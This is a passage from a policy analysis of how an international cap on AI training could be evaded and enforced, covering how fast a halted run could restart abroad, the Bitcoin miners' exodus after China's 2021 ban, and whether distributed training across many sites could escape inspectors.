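The build times for Colossus 2 and its competitors come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as quoted in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI calls the four months it took to build Colossus 1 astonishing and says such projects usually take one to two years. xAI saved time by putting the cluster in an old factory.

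An empty building would shorten the wait but not remove it. In estimating opening dates, Epoch AI assumes that a data center opens 150 days after its roof is finished, which gives workers time to fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect the network. xAI needed only 19 days from installing the racks to starting training, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter. That is probably close to the minimum for a cluster of that size.

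Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than building it. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that builders in most American markets need 18 to 24 months for the shell, but the national average wait for power is four years. A foreign government that wanted the project could put it ahead of other users, or the developer could bring in its own generators, so the American average is a poor forecast for a hub elsewhere. In a country with a weak grid, though, the wait might be as long or longer.

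The developer would also need to buy the chips. Nvidia's production could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year, according to *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026). That is slightly more than Nvidia's revenue in its latest reported quarter. The usual wait for tens of thousands of chips is around half a year, according to Epoch AI. The 40,000 needed here would be less than 0.2% of the 23.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship in 2027, so a rich buyer could probably outbid others if suppliers were willing and legally able to sell to it.

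A new site would therefore delay the restart by at least four months, and more likely by one to two years. The developer would then need another 58 days to finish the run. By then, better algorithms might have made the old checkpoint much less valuable, especially if developers elsewhere had kept working, so the developer might start a new model instead.

### Software and staff

The developer may have to adapt its software even if the chips are ready. A large run splits the model among thousands of chips, and the best way to split it depends on the chips' memory and the network between them. Engineers would divide up the checkpoint again for the new cluster, adjust the program, and rerun some of the last steps before the halt to check that the results match. This might take only a few days if the new cluster has the same type of chips and a similar network.

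Small differences between chips can cause large problems. Colossus 1 contains three types of Nvidia chip, the H100, the H200 and the newer GB200, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that SpaceX rented the site out after struggling to use it for its own Grok models. The difficulties included the mix of chips, an aging network and delays in communicating with sites more than 10 miles away. SpaceX's newer sites use only one generation of chip, Blackwell.

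Switching to another manufacturer's chips would be harder. Google, Amazon and Huawei all make AI chips that need different low-level software from Nvidia's. The model's parameters would transfer, but engineers might need weeks or months to rewrite parts of the program, restore its speed and find errors. Companies rarely publish how long this takes. A developer that already trained on several kinds of chip would adapt faster. A developer that needed three months would spend longer on the software than on the rest of the run.

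Moving the staff could be harder than moving the model. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a leading company could not leave secretly, because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees and move large amounts of money and equipment. It considers a company trying to escape American control permanently. Finishing one run takes fewer people, and the engineers could work remotely from their home country.

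Keeping the engineers at home would save time but leave them within reach of the government that ordered the halt. A small team abroad would be harder for that government to reach, but it would need people who could keep the run going when chips failed or the results looked wrong. Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese engineers' trip to Malaysia took several months to prepare, even though only four people traveled.

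### Different stages of training

The example is about pre-training. In the reinforcement learning that comes later, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing attempts, which groups of chips can do separately. A hub with mixed chips or a slower network might therefore be good enough for this stage, even if it were unsuitable for pre-training.

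However, the developer would have more software to move. A model learning to write code needs somewhere to run the code and a way to test it, and a model learning to operate other programs needs copies of those programs. Setting these up again might take longer than copying the checkpoint. Chips may also sit idle while slow tasks finish.

If this stage had only 2 × 10^25 FLOP left, a tenth of the amount in the example, 100,000 H100s would need 6 days at 40% utilization or 12 days at 20%. The model would also be useful throughout, because it has already finished pre-training. The developer could stop early and keep most of the improvement made so far.

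### Advance notice and copies abroad

Advance notice would let a developer do most of the slow work before the order took effect. The delay after the order would then be:

delay = preparation time − notice, or zero if the notice is longer

If a developer needed 90 days to remove other customers from a hub and had 60 days' notice of an order to halt, it could restart its run there 30 days after the order took effect. With six months' notice, it could have the cluster, software and staff ready by the day the order took effect. It might not need to move the run, because with 100,000 H100s at home it could finish the example run there within 60 days' notice.

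The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty allows 120 days for declaring clusters, almost exactly the time xAI took to build Colossus 1. A developer that had already sent chips abroad could use those months to prepare the move. Public negotiations would give it more notice before the treaty was signed.

Diplomats could not easily prevent developers from preparing to move abroad before an agreement took full effect. Scher and colleagues favor introducing their agreement in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent, because governments are not yet ready for the full version. This approach may be the only one with a chance of adoption, but it would also give developers months or years to sign leases abroad. Governments could reduce the problem with an immediate, temporary limit on large runs while talks continued, but they would need to agree on that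 limit first.

A developer that already had a copy of its checkpoint abroad would not need to transfer one after the order. It could send its 16-terabyte checkpoint to another country every week for backup, and each transfer would take a day and a half on a 1-gigabit connection. If the government then seized the latest copy at home, the developer would lose about a week's work. If the copy abroad were 30 days old, the developer would have to repeat 30 days of training, so on clusters of the same size it would need 88 days to finish instead of 58.

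### How much warning inspectors would have

Inspectors' warning time depends on when the first outward sign appears and how long they take to notice it. It can be calculated as:

warning = time from the first sign to the end of the run − time to notice the sign

The table compares delays of 30 and 90 days in noticing. The 30-day delay is similar to the IAEA's goal for detecting diverted bomb material, and 90 days is how often members would update their chip registers under the If Anyone Builds It draft. The run takes 58 days in every case.

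| Case | First sign | Sign to end of run | Warning if noticed after 30 days | Warning if noticed after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer already rents the hub | Training restarts | 58 days | 28 days | None |
| Other customers must leave | They receive 90 days' notice | 148 days | 118 days | 58 days |
| New site, at Colossus 1's speed | Construction starts | 180 days | 150 days | 90 days |
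| New site, built in 15 months | Construction starts | About 17 months | About 16 months | About 14 months |

Construction gives the most warning because it is hard to hide. Large data centers have enormous cooling equipment, which Epoch AI uses to estimate their capacity from satellite images. Low-resolution images are available about every three days in clear weather. *AI data centers* reports that Epoch AI's public database covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments have better satellites and could presumably find more sites.

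A hub that switched from serving customers to training would look much the same from above, so inspectors would need information from the operator, its customers or its staff. The trip to Malaysia took place in early March 2025, but *The Wall Street Journal* did not report it until June. A week later, the Malaysian government was still checking the reports, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Three months would be long enough to finish the run in the example. But nobody was enforcing a training cap at the time, and authorities might notice faster if they were looking for a particular developer.

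A halt order would give them that advantage, because they would know which company had the checkpoint, how much training remained and who had been working on it. They could then watch for staff leaving or large payments to foreign data centers. Since November 2026, American rules have also required foreign data centers to identify the end users when they serve companies from countries such as China and Russia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). These rules would be more useful against a halted Chinese developer than a halted American one.

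None of these warning times would be long enough to prevent a breach of the strictest limits. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows only 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model, and 100,000 H100s would pass that amount in 42 minutes. Once training restarted, governments could realistically only try to stop the developer from finishing the run.

They would also have less time than the table suggests if a partly improved model were dangerous. After 29 days, the developer would have completed half the remaining computation and could send the new checkpoint to another country. If the first hub were then closed, the developer would lose only the training done since the last copy, plus the time spent waiting for another cluster.

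Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips intact might make breakout too fast for other countries to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still chose to allow the chips so that people could keep using today's AI models, and they are optimistic that strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Monitoring of a hub outside the agreement would have to begin before the halt order, since a developer with chips already running there could restart within days.

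## Where Bitcoin miners went after China's 2021 ban

China hosted more Bitcoin mining than any other country when its government banned the activity in 2021. Within about six months, the worldwide network regained nearly all the computing power it had lost. This is the best-measured case of a rule driving large-scale computing out of a country, although the data have serious weaknesses.

Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing. The winner adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives new bitcoins and fees. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

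### The ban

In May 2021, a Chinese State Council committee on financial stability signaled a crackdown on mining and trading (Global Times, 2021). Local authorities closed sites over the following weeks. Analysts estimated that more than 70% of the country's mining capacity went offline during one week in June (Mellor, 2021, *Bitcoin miners have returned to the record activity*).

In September 2021 the national planning commission banned new mining projects and made enforcement part of how local governments are assessed on energy saving (Xinhua, *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining*, 2021). In its notice, the commission also pressed existing projects to close faster and barred miners from passing off their sites as data centers, according to China Justice Observer.

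A ban in one country makes mining more profitable everywhere else. The network pays out the same total reward however many machines compete for it, so a miner's expected income is:

income = total reward × miner's hashrate ÷ total hashrate

Bitcoin's total hashrate, the computing power used for mining, fell by 38% in June 2021. Once Bitcoin's software had lowered the difficulty of mining to match, each remaining machine could expect to earn about 1.6 times as many bitcoins as before. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that this extra profit attracts machines to other countries until the hashrate recovers, unless the ban permanently lowers Bitcoin's price.

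### Where the hashrate went

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge, published estimates of each country's share of the total.

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

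*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) points out that China's share of Bitcoin mining had been falling long before the ban. Mining was already growing in the countries that gained most afterwards. A company that needed somewhere to put its machines could call an existing host, and one large Kazakh firm received dozens of calls a day from China.

The shares exaggerate how much mining moved between April and August. If China's 46% had shut down and no machines had moved, the American share would still have risen to 31% and Kazakhstan's to 15%, because the total was smaller. Absolute figures are a better guide, and Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the United States at 26 EH/s in June 2021, 43 in August and 71 the following January. Some of that increase came from newly made machines, which the data do not separate from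 machines that had left China.

Total hashrate fell to a low of 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it was 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s. The recovery took about six months from the low, or seven from the mid-May peak.

Estimates of the hashrate's low point differ. One estimate, from Mellor, is 85 EH/s in July. Analysts infer hashrate from how quickly miners find new blocks, which depends partly on luck, so the daily figures fluctuate. Estimates of the recovery differ less. Mellor reported 175 EH/s in early December, compared with a record of about 180 EH/s before the ban.

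### How researchers located the miners

Most miners join a pool, which combines their hashrate and divides the rewards. Their machines connect to the pool's servers, so the pool can estimate each miner's country from its IP address. Three or four pools sent the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance totals by country without revealing individual addresses, according to the Centre's *Methodology*. These pools had 32 to 38% of the world's hashrate, and the Centre assumed that the rest was distributed across countries in the same way. Most of the pools had been based in China, so the early figures may have overstated China's share.

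Miners can hide their location by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay in a different country. In August 2021 the data placed 4.7% of the world's hashrate in Ireland and 4.5% in Germany, about 11 EH/s in total, but *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) found little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country.

Relays could have distorted both the fall in China's reported hashrate to zero and its rebound. The reported hashrate rose from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September, too fast for miners to have found or built that many hidden sites. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign relays just after the ban and switched to relays inside China once they felt more confident. Relays inside China cost them less income, because a slow connection can make a miner lose a reward.

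The published totals support this explanation. They imply a worldwide hashrate of about 121 EH/s in August and 137 EH/s in September. If 30 EH/s of the September total was in China, the hashrate reported everywhere else must have fallen by about 14 EH/s in a month when miners were supposedly setting up abroad. If those 14 EH/s had been in China all along, China's true share in August was about 12%, or higher if foreign capacity was growing.

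The same error would have inflated other countries' shares in August. But the American gain looks real, because the US share kept rising after the Chinese miners reappeared in the data.

### Mining that stayed in China

By January 2022 China had about 40 EH/s of mining capacity, down from roughly 80 before the ban, assuming its April 2021 share applied at the network's pre-ban peak. The ban therefore seems to have removed about half of the country's mining, and about a fifth of the recovered network was operating there illegally. Underground miners mostly used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

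Some state-owned organizations broke the ban. In November 2021 China's planning commission said it would focus its crackdown on industrial-scale mining and on these organizations, which could face punitive electricity prices (Forkast).

The Cambridge series ends in January 2022. Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, an industry data service that also uses information on machine sales and software (Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026)), so they aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Hashrate Index estimated China's share of the world total at 14% in October 2025, while another firm, CryptoQuant, estimated 15 to 20%, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025).

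Sales figures give some independent support. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Miners told Reuters they were using cheap power in Xinjiang that the grid could not carry to other regions. A source at a machine maker added that some local governments had built too many data centers and had spare computing power.

*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that China had 12.2% of global hashrate, or 115 EH/s, in the third quarter of 2026. This is more than it had before the ban, although modern machines produce much more hashrate from the same electricity. Authorities raided miners in Xinjiang in December 2025, and ForkLog reports that experts linked the raids to a fall in hashrate from 125 to 120 EH/s.

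A government that joined a training cap might have similar trouble at home, particularly where local officials had expensive data centers sitting idle. But five years of illegal mining show only that many small operators can survive a ban, not that someone could hide one large AI training run.

### Kazakhstan's response

Some miners moved to Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power and a border with China. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) describes trucks full of mining machines crossing that border after the ban. Large companies put the machines in purpose-built farms near northern power stations. Others took less care over where they put them, and a student at a party in Almaty found two rooms of an apartment full of running machines.

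Kazakhstan's electricity use rose by 8% in 2021, compared with the usual 1 to 2%, and local power cuts spread. In November officials estimated that illegal mining farms might be using up to twice as much electricity as registered ones (Fortune, 2021). President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained that the country was second in the world for mining but saw practically no financial return.

By then, power limits were already driving some miners out. The government also planned to charge registered miners an extra 1 tenge, about a quarter of a US cent, per kilowatt-hour from 2022. The national grid operator cut off miners' power from 24 January to the end of the month (Bloomberg, *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*). On the 25th, a blackout hit Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and southern Kazakhstan. The miners denied causing it, and the head of their trade association said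 they had been without power since the 17th (Neftegaz.RU).

Officials closed sites with a combined capacity of 202 megawatts in February, and in March they announced the closure of 106 farms, 51 of them by force. Some of the owners they named were relatives or allies of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev. Estecahandy thinks the campaign was partly political because it cut off income to a rival faction. A law in force since April 2023 requires licenses for the sites and the machines.

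Registration did not always protect miners. One entrepreneur told Estecahandy that she had declared her small farms in 2021 to pay the proper electricity rate. Police soon came to close them and said they had found her through the declaration, while undeclared farms she knew of kept running. A register of AI clusters would likewise discourage honest owners from signing up if they expected to lose their chips.

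Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to about 15 EH/s, less than 2% of the world total, and the country had dropped out of the top ten. Its government has since changed its policy again, with a decree that includes tax exemptions and provisions for gas-powered mining.

A host country can therefore decide to cut off foreign operators without any outside pressure. But Kazakhstan cut the miners off about eight months after the Chinese announcement, which would be long enough for four of the 58-day training runs calculated earlier. One such run would also strain the grid much less than the miners did, since it would need only about 80 megawatts, while Kazakhstan's total demand for power rose by 1,500 megawatts in 2021. Power shortages would be a bigger constraint on a gigawatt campus.

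### How far the comparison carries over

Mining machines are unusually easy to move. Before the ban, miners in China moved many of them every year to follow cheap hydropower. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during the rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%. A mining farm needs electricity, cooling and an internet connection but few staff, and it can operate from shipping containers.

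Bitcoin mining machines work independently and need very little bandwidth, so a miner who gets a tenth of them running abroad immediately earns about a tenth of the former income. Chips training one AI model, however, have to exchange large amounts of data, and a tenth of a cluster would take ten times as long to finish the run. If moving simple mining machines took the industry six months, physically moving large AI clusters would probably take longer.

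Unlike the miners, an AI developer can leave its hardware behind and take over a cluster abroad. A miner's income depends on owning or renting specialized machines, and most of the world's mining machines were already in use at the time of the ban.

AI chips can also do more kinds of work than Bitcoin-mining chips. In *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared Bitcoin with Ethereum, a rival network then mined mainly on graphics chips, the general type from which AI chips developed. After the ban, Bitcoin's hashrate fell by 51% from its peak and Ethereum's by 26%. Bitcoin mining also became concentrated among fewer producers for more than six months, while Ethereum showed little lasting change. Ju and colleagues attribute the difference to the flexibility of graphics chips, which owners can resell, reuse or replace with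 rented ones. But Ethereum also had a smaller share of its mining in China. Although the result held when they adjusted for exposure to the ban, a comparison of two networks cannot fully separate the two causes.

China's ban left mining machines with no legal use in the country, so owners had to move them, sell them or break the law. Under a training cap, AI chips would still have legal uses at home, so their owners would have less reason to send them abroad, which could reduce leakage. Mining machines could also cross borders without the American licenses that advanced AI chips often need.

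The political conditions differed even more, because China acted alone. The United States, which gained the most mining, would be a party to the kind of cap considered here. Kazakhstan and the other receiving countries had no agreement to honor and faced no penalty for accepting the machines. The speed of the recovery is therefore evidence of how fast mining can relocate when nobody tries to stop it.

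China could also achieve much of what it wanted even if every miner moved abroad, because its stated aims included saving energy and reducing financial risk at home. Mining in Texas did not undermine either aim, but an AI training run that moved abroad could defeat the purpose of a cap.

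## Whether spreading training over many sites hides it

Many Bitcoin miners survived China's ban at small, scattered sites, but an AI developer would find this harder because its chips have to work together. Distributed training means training one model on chips at several sites that exchange updates over a network. It lets a developer use several smaller clusters instead of one large one, which could give inspectors more places to search and less to see at each.

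### How several sites train one model

In most distributed training, every site has a complete copy of the model and its own part of the training data. Each site runs some data through its copy and calculates how to adjust each parameter. In an ordinary data center, the chips combine these adjustments after every batch, so all the copies stay identical.

Spreading training over home internet connections would be far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. Training the model took about 235,000 updates, so with one exchange per update the run would last about 5,000 years.

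The usual solution is to exchange updates less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which sites train alone for many steps between exchanges. In its simplest form, one round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps and ends with slightly different parameters, θₘ.
3. The sites calculate the average change, Δ = average of (θ − θₘ).
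4. They all move to θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the move, and begin the next round.

If the sites synchronize every 500 training steps (H = 500), they need only a five-hundredth of the bandwidth that synchronizing at every step would take. "DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" reports only a small loss of quality at this setting. Developers can cut bandwidth further by rounding the numbers they send or by sending only the largest changes.

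The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging does not fully repair the damage. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, according to experiments that Epoch AI cites. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, a run on n sites would need this many times the computation of a run at a single site:

multiplier = 1.5^(log n ÷ log 8)

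The multiplier is about 6 for 10,000 sites. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has tried a run with that many sites.

Newer methods may lose less. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which groups of chips don't have to wait for one another. A central program collects parts of the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the merged version. With eight groups, the results matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that often broke down, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

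The largest of those experiments took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of a leading model's training run. Douillard and colleagues found that their method performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow. This is encouraging for developers, but applying the trend to a frontier run would mean extrapolating far beyond the experiments.

### The largest public runs

Several groups have trained models over the internet. In the table, the size of each run is estimated as six times its parameters times its tokens, except for Grok 4, where the figure is Epoch AI's estimate.

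| Model | How the developer trained it | Parameters | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 14 sites | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, about 17 participants at a time | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | Internet, 330 computers | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| Grok 4 | Large data centers | Not public | 5 × 10^26 |

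All four internet runs are in the range where Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring, and none reached 10^24 FLOP, the level at which they would prohibit training. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about a thousand times as much computation as the largest of the four.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of its kind. Anyone with suitable chips could join, and a blockchain-based system rewarded participants whose updates improved the model. At least 70 took part at some point. They trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over connections of no more than 500 megabits a second, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time.

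Covenant-72B was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in ordinary data centers on nearly twice as much data. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Llama's 65.6%, but did worse on some tests of common sense. This is good evidence that the method works at that scale, although the best models were much better than Llama 2 by 2026.

Covenant-72B's organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 20 H100-equivalents, so each would have had to register under the draft agreement. At its full strength of 20 participants, the network would have needed almost five months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

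*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 computers, most with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. Each computer held only part of the model, and training continued while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system produced 63% as much training per unit of computing power as H100s in a data center.

Even a nonprofit can train a larger model than Covenant-72B with a conventional cluster. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on donated computing capacity that was due to finish its first stage on December 1. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as the Covenant-72B run.

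Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because separate machines can produce the model's attempts at each task. More than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, a model that the startup Prime Intellect improved this way. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that one later benchmark rated INTELLECT-2 below the model it started from, but they could not tell whether distributed training was the cause.

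Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs has recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because developers of internet runs would struggle to gather enough chips. The leading startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, by Kryś and colleagues' count. That would pay for about 5 megawatts of capacity at the $30 billion a gigawatt quoted earlier for large data centers.

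### Linking large data centers

Large companies already train models across data centers they control. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a power station with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber.

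The run would take 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. The sites would exchange updates about every five seconds, so their copies of the model would stay in sync. Signals would take about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, but the amount of data is a bigger problem, because the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. To finish each exchange within a quarter of a second, the company would need links carrying 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic.

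The network linking the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Exchanging data between them would lengthen the training run by five days at most. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough power for them, because linked sites are more complicated to run and need permits in many places.

Hubs in different countries would rarely have such links, but they could exchange updates less often. A full update for a trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision is 16 terabits, which takes 160 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second. If the hubs exchanged updates once an hour and stopped training each time, they would lose less than 5% of their time. So a developer could probably combine large hubs on different continents, with some loss of quality.

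### A few hubs or many small sites

Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organization runs it at several sites, and "decentralized" when a community runs it with no central coordinator. For an agreement that limits training, the size of the sites matters at least as much as who coordinates them.

In the earlier example, a halted run needed another 58 days on 100,000 H100s. If the developer instead rented 12,500 H100s in each of eight countries, the run would take 87 days with the loss that Epoch AI cites for eight sites, or still 58 days if the newest methods worked perfectly. Each hub would have almost 800 times the number of chips at which the draft agreement requires registration. Governments could find sites this large through customs records, satellite images and ordinary intelligence work.

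Using eight hubs would therefore do little to hide the run, but it would make it harder to stop. If one host government closed its hub, the other seven could continue at seven-eighths of the speed, and each could already have a full copy of the model. But the developer would need eight separate deals, and any host or cloud company could report the run.

Small sites can weaken a threshold, because inspectors learn little about them under a rule that covers only large clusters. But a registration threshold matters only where there is a register, so a hub in a country outside the agreement has no legal reason to stay small. Secret networks of small sites are mainly a danger in member countries, whose governments might cheat at home or might have signed without meaning to enforce the rules.

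### The chance of finding a site

Suppose an operation has n sites and inspectors have an independent chance p of finding each one. The chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of sites | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Splitting an operation into smaller sites makes each one harder to find but gives inspectors more sites to find. If there are n sites and inspectors have a small chance p of finding each one, their chance of finding at least one depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number they would find. If a site half as large is half as easy to find, splitting every site in two leaves that average unchanged. Dispersal therefore helps the developer only if p falls faster than the size of the site. A network of 10,000 sites would have at least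 an even chance of escaping notice only if p were below about 1 in 14,000.

A longer run is also more likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 1% chance of finding each site every month, their chance of finding at least one of 100 sites rises from 63% in the first month to 95% within three months. If spreading the training over many sites makes it less efficient, the run takes longer and the risk of detection grows.

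Real sites, however, share an owner, suppliers and software, so their chances of being found are not independent. A single discovery could expose many of them, but the same connections can also protect them all at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government is shielding the whole network, in which case inspectors find nothing, and a 50% chance that it isn't, in which case they have a 2% chance of finding each site. The average is still 1% per site, but the chance of finding at least one of 100 sites is 43%, compared with 63% if the sites were independent. Adding more sites could never raise it above 50%.

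Finding one site may also achieve very little. With 100 sites (n) and a 1% chance of finding each one (p), inspectors would find one on average, and the other 99 could continue training. If each discovery has a chance q of leading to the rest of the network, the chance of exposing the network is 1 − (1 − pq)^n. This is 39% if q is 50%, but only 10% if q is 10%. An inspection body would need people to visit buildings and investigators who could trace payments and equipment.

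### Proving what a site did

A room full of AI chips would not prove a violation, because the draft agreement allows people to keep small unregistered clusters, and most owners would presumably use them for ordinary work. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, acknowledges that someone caught with one site of a secret network could deny doing anything prohibited. Inspectors would have to show that the site was working with other sites.

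*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips. Cloud companies record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and bandwidth the chips take. Researchers have used this kind of information to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud companies. One company's records also don't show what its customer does elsewhere or on privately owned chips.

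Electricity use is a cruder sign of training, since a climate simulation can also draw a lot of power for weeks. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

False alarms could overwhelm inspectors even if a test were fairly accurate. Suppose a country has 10,000 small computing sites and 100 of them belong to a secret network. A test that is wrong 5% of the time for both secret and innocent sites would flag 95 of the secret sites and 495 innocent ones. Only about 16% of the flagged sites would be part of the network. The test would still be useful for deciding where to look first, but a government would need much better evidence before accusing another country of cheating.

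### What could give an operation away

MIRI argues that a secret network would probably fail because it would need chips, largely regardless of whether anyone could recognize its training. The parties to the agreement would begin by finding and tracking most existing chips, and sales records would then show how many were missing. This might work only in part, since the evidence on chips smuggled into China gives a rough total but does not show where most of them are. Records would be more useful if governments also controlled the supply of new chips.

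A network with many sites also needs many leases, electricity contracts and deliveries. Rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers could reveal that one organization is behind several accounts. These rules are fairly easy to apply at a single company but, according to Ansari, hard to coordinate, because a customer can deal with several companies in different countries.

People may be the greatest weakness in a plan to hide training by spreading it over many sites. MIRI expects a secret frontier run to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report it. The draft agreement offers rewards and protection to those who do.

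This argument is persuasive when applied to the engineers in charge, who would know what they were training. It is weaker for a technician who looks after a few machines and, like the Khan network's Malaysian supplier, may not know what they are for. The Khan network lasted 16 years, and a training run would need to stay secret for only months.

The draft would also let the United States and China carry out random inspections and visit suspected sites. Inspectors might then use records or network connections at one site to find others. These powers would apply only in member countries, and recent experience in Iran shows that a member can stop cooperating. Elsewhere, governments would have to rely on satellites, informants and spies unless the host country let inspectors in.

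### The memory limit

In April 2026 MIRI changed the draft's definition of a cluster that owners must register. The original limit of 16 H100-equivalents already applied to separate machines working jointly on a task, so it covered distributed training, but MIRI was concerned that inspectors might be unable to enforce it.

The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. Counting memory makes sense because training a large model takes so much of it. The training state of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 16 terabytes, more than 12 times the new limit. Some newer chips also have much more memory than an H100 for the same speed, which a limit on speed alone would not account for.

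According to MIRI, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and would force the developer to use five times as many sites. More sites should make the network easier to detect. If inspectors had a 1% chance of finding each site, going from 100 sites to 500 would raise their chance of finding at least one from 63% to over 99%. The increase would be smaller if the new sites had fewer chips and were therefore harder to find.

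MIRI's claim that the amendment closes the loophole is probably too strong. Its estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs that nobody has attempted. MIRI also announced the change before publishing the full research behind it. Doubling the cost might stop a company but would matter less to a government that had already decided to cheat.

### Whether dispersal defeats limits on computing

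The American policy writer Dean Ball objected to rules based on computing power in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in autumn 2024. He argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If governments raise the threshold to spare them, models with dangerous abilities may fall below it as algorithms improve. Distributed training also lets developers hide how much computing power they are using. Ball expected distributed training to improve because almost everyone in AI would benefit, including companies short of electricity and Chinese developers short of chips.

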